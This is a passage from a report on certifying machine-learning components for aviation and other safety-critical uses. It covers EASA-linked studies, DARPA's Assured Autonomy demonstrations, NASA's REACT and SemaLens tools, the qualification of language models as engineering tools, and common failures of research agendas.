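- On data, they identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. No tool they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, so every result needed expert interpretation.
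- On generalisation, theoretical limits on the drop in performance were precise for some moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.
- On robustness, formal methods could mostly prove properties only around individual inputs, except for networks with few inputs.

They combined the more useful methods into a six-step development process with checks at each step. The process is designed for supervised models trained before they enter service, so it would help the landing aid's team more than the chemical plant's.

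The negative results are valuable because EASA can see from them which of its objectives applicants can't yet meet with a tool alone. The project's criteria for success were weaker. Its target for damage detection was 95% accuracy, and Belkacem and colleagues themselves question what such a figure means without knowing how the 5% of errors are distributed. If most of the missed damage were lightning strikes near a fuel tank, 95% would be a poor result. A target taken from a hazard analysis would have limited the misses separately for each kind of damage.

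### DARPA's attempt: Assured Autonomy

*Assured Autonomy*, from the US defence research agency DARPA, says that current methods wrongly assume a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA's programme aimed to replace one-off approval with continual assurance, in which developers gather evidence during design and update it as the system and its surroundings change. DARPA planned to link claims to evidence that holds only under stated conditions, and to add monitors and guards for use during operation.

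DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on real vehicles that ended the 18-month first phase. Researchers working with Boeing tested a small aircraft that taxied by camera. Their software detected an obstacle and steered around it, and when the researchers obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. HRL Laboratories put a network on a military off-road vehicle to separate the ground from obstacles in laser measurements. It also used computer-checked proofs and a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model. A third group worked on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map.

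These demonstrations show that several techniques can work together outside the laboratory. They provide less evidence for certification, because DARPA reports no failure rates, and the taxiing aircraft's safest response was to stop, which an aircraft in the air can't do. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said the next phase needed to cover more hazard scenarios and make the methods more robust to changes in the environment.

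A later summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a set of assurance tools, a research community, a competition for neural network verifiers and many publications. These are good outputs for a research programme, but a civil applicant would still need an authority willing to say what a successful demonstration would count towards, as Airbus had.

### Language models that write requirements and tests

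Translating requirements into formal logic takes specialists a lot of time, and language models could do much of the drafting. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), a paper from NASA Ames, proposes a system called REACT for this. An engineer enters a requirement in ordinary English, and a language model lists its possible meanings in a restricted form of English that allows only one reading per sentence. Formal tools find situations in which those meanings differ, and the engineer accepts or rejects each situation until one meaning is left. The system then translates that meaning into logic, checks it for conflicts with other requirements and generates tests.

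Suppose the landing aid's requirement is "The aid shall withhold guidance after an alarm." REACT might show an engineer a landing approach in which the alarm sounds for two seconds and then stops. The engineer can decide whether guidance should return without reading any logic, and the answer removes an ambiguity that two programmers might have resolved differently.

A companion system, SemaLens, would use models trained on pictures and text to examine perception networks and their test data. It would score how well each picture matches a phrase such as "wet runway", and count the condition as covered if the score is high enough. This could help find missing conditions, the third gap in the ranking. But the scoring model is itself a learned component. If it mistook shiny dry tarmac for wet tarmac, a data set with no wet runways could appear to cover them. Mavridou and colleagues present both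 systems as research ideas and report no evaluation of either.

### Qualifying a language model as a tool

DO-330, the current aviation standard for tool qualification, bases the rigour of qualification on the possible effects of a tool's errors and how critical the software is. EASA applied a similar principle to AI tools in September 2026. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Anyone who relies on the output in safety-related work without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

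Qualifying a language model would be difficult. Caveat's developers could test it on representative cases because Caveat applies the same logic to every program, but a language model that translates 100 requirements correctly may still mistranslate the next one. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a team would have to check 3,000 translations and find no errors. For a project with only 500 requirements, checking every translation would be less work.

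The result also wouldn't last. According to the summary of DO-330 in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), changing a tool requires requalification, though analysing the change can limit how much the team has to repeat. If a supplier updated its model every few months, the team would have to keep restarting that work, so it would need a fixed version.

Using a second language model to check the first is a weak safeguard. Suppose each model gets 2% of the 500 translations wrong, which is 10 errors. If their mistakes were independent, the second model would miss about one error every five projects. If they shared half their mistakes, it would miss about five errors in every project. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different suppliers.

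It is usually better to let the model propose and have something more trustworthy decide. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam in a wing. An AI system wrote the program that defined the spar's shape. The program had to pass 23 conventional checks before anyone used it, and it passed on the first attempt. Established software calculated the stresses. Some of them looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so the workflow sent those results to an engineer instead of accepting them.

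Tan does not claim that the spar is safe. The paper also distinguishes whether the checker is sound from whether the formal requirement matches what the engineers meant. All 23 checks could be correct and still omit the hole for a fuel pipe.

Generated tests have a similar weakness. If a language model writes a test with the wrong expected result, correct code will fail the test and someone will investigate, but if it omits a test, no failure will alert anyone. In conventional software, a team can find such omissions by measuring structural coverage, so it can use generated tests without trusting the generator very much. Structural coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, so language models are safer to use on the conventional parts of a system than on the neural network, where help is most needed.

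### How agendas go wrong

Researchers often choose a benchmark because it is public, small and makes results easy to compare. After several years, they may have excellent results on a task that no applicant wants to certify. For example, a distant runway would almost disappear in the tiny images that the 2026 verification competition uses for object detection. The ACAS Xu networks were a better choice because they came from a real aviation function and had properties that engineers cared about. Small benchmarks are useful for developing methods, but a research agenda should include the next, more realistic benchmark and the result that would justify moving to it.

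Another mistake is to pursue a guarantee that doesn't address any hazard identified in the hazard analysis. For example, a neural network that helps land aircraft can tolerate every imperceptible change to its input pixels and still fail whenever the sun is low and the runway is wet. Explanation methods have a similar problem. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification, all from or living in German-speaking countries. The interviewees thought explanations could help developers find biases and faults, but expected them to contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information. Developers often chose a method because it was easy to use, even when they doubted its reliability. Research on explanation methods can still be worth funding for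 debugging, but a project meant to produce certification evidence should specify which claim that evidence would support.

Leaving out the assessor makes both mistakes more likely. A research team may spend three years showing that a detector catches 90% of errors, and then learn that the authority wanted to know whether the detector and the network fail together. Regulators belonged to the DO-333 group from its early years, but none took part in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop. Regulators can't join every project, and some early research is too uncertain to need them. But before paying for a large demonstration, a funder could ask an assessor to write down which claim a success would support, what result would be good enough, and what evidence would still be missing. If no assessor will do this, the project may still be good science, but the funder shouldn't expect it to change an approval.
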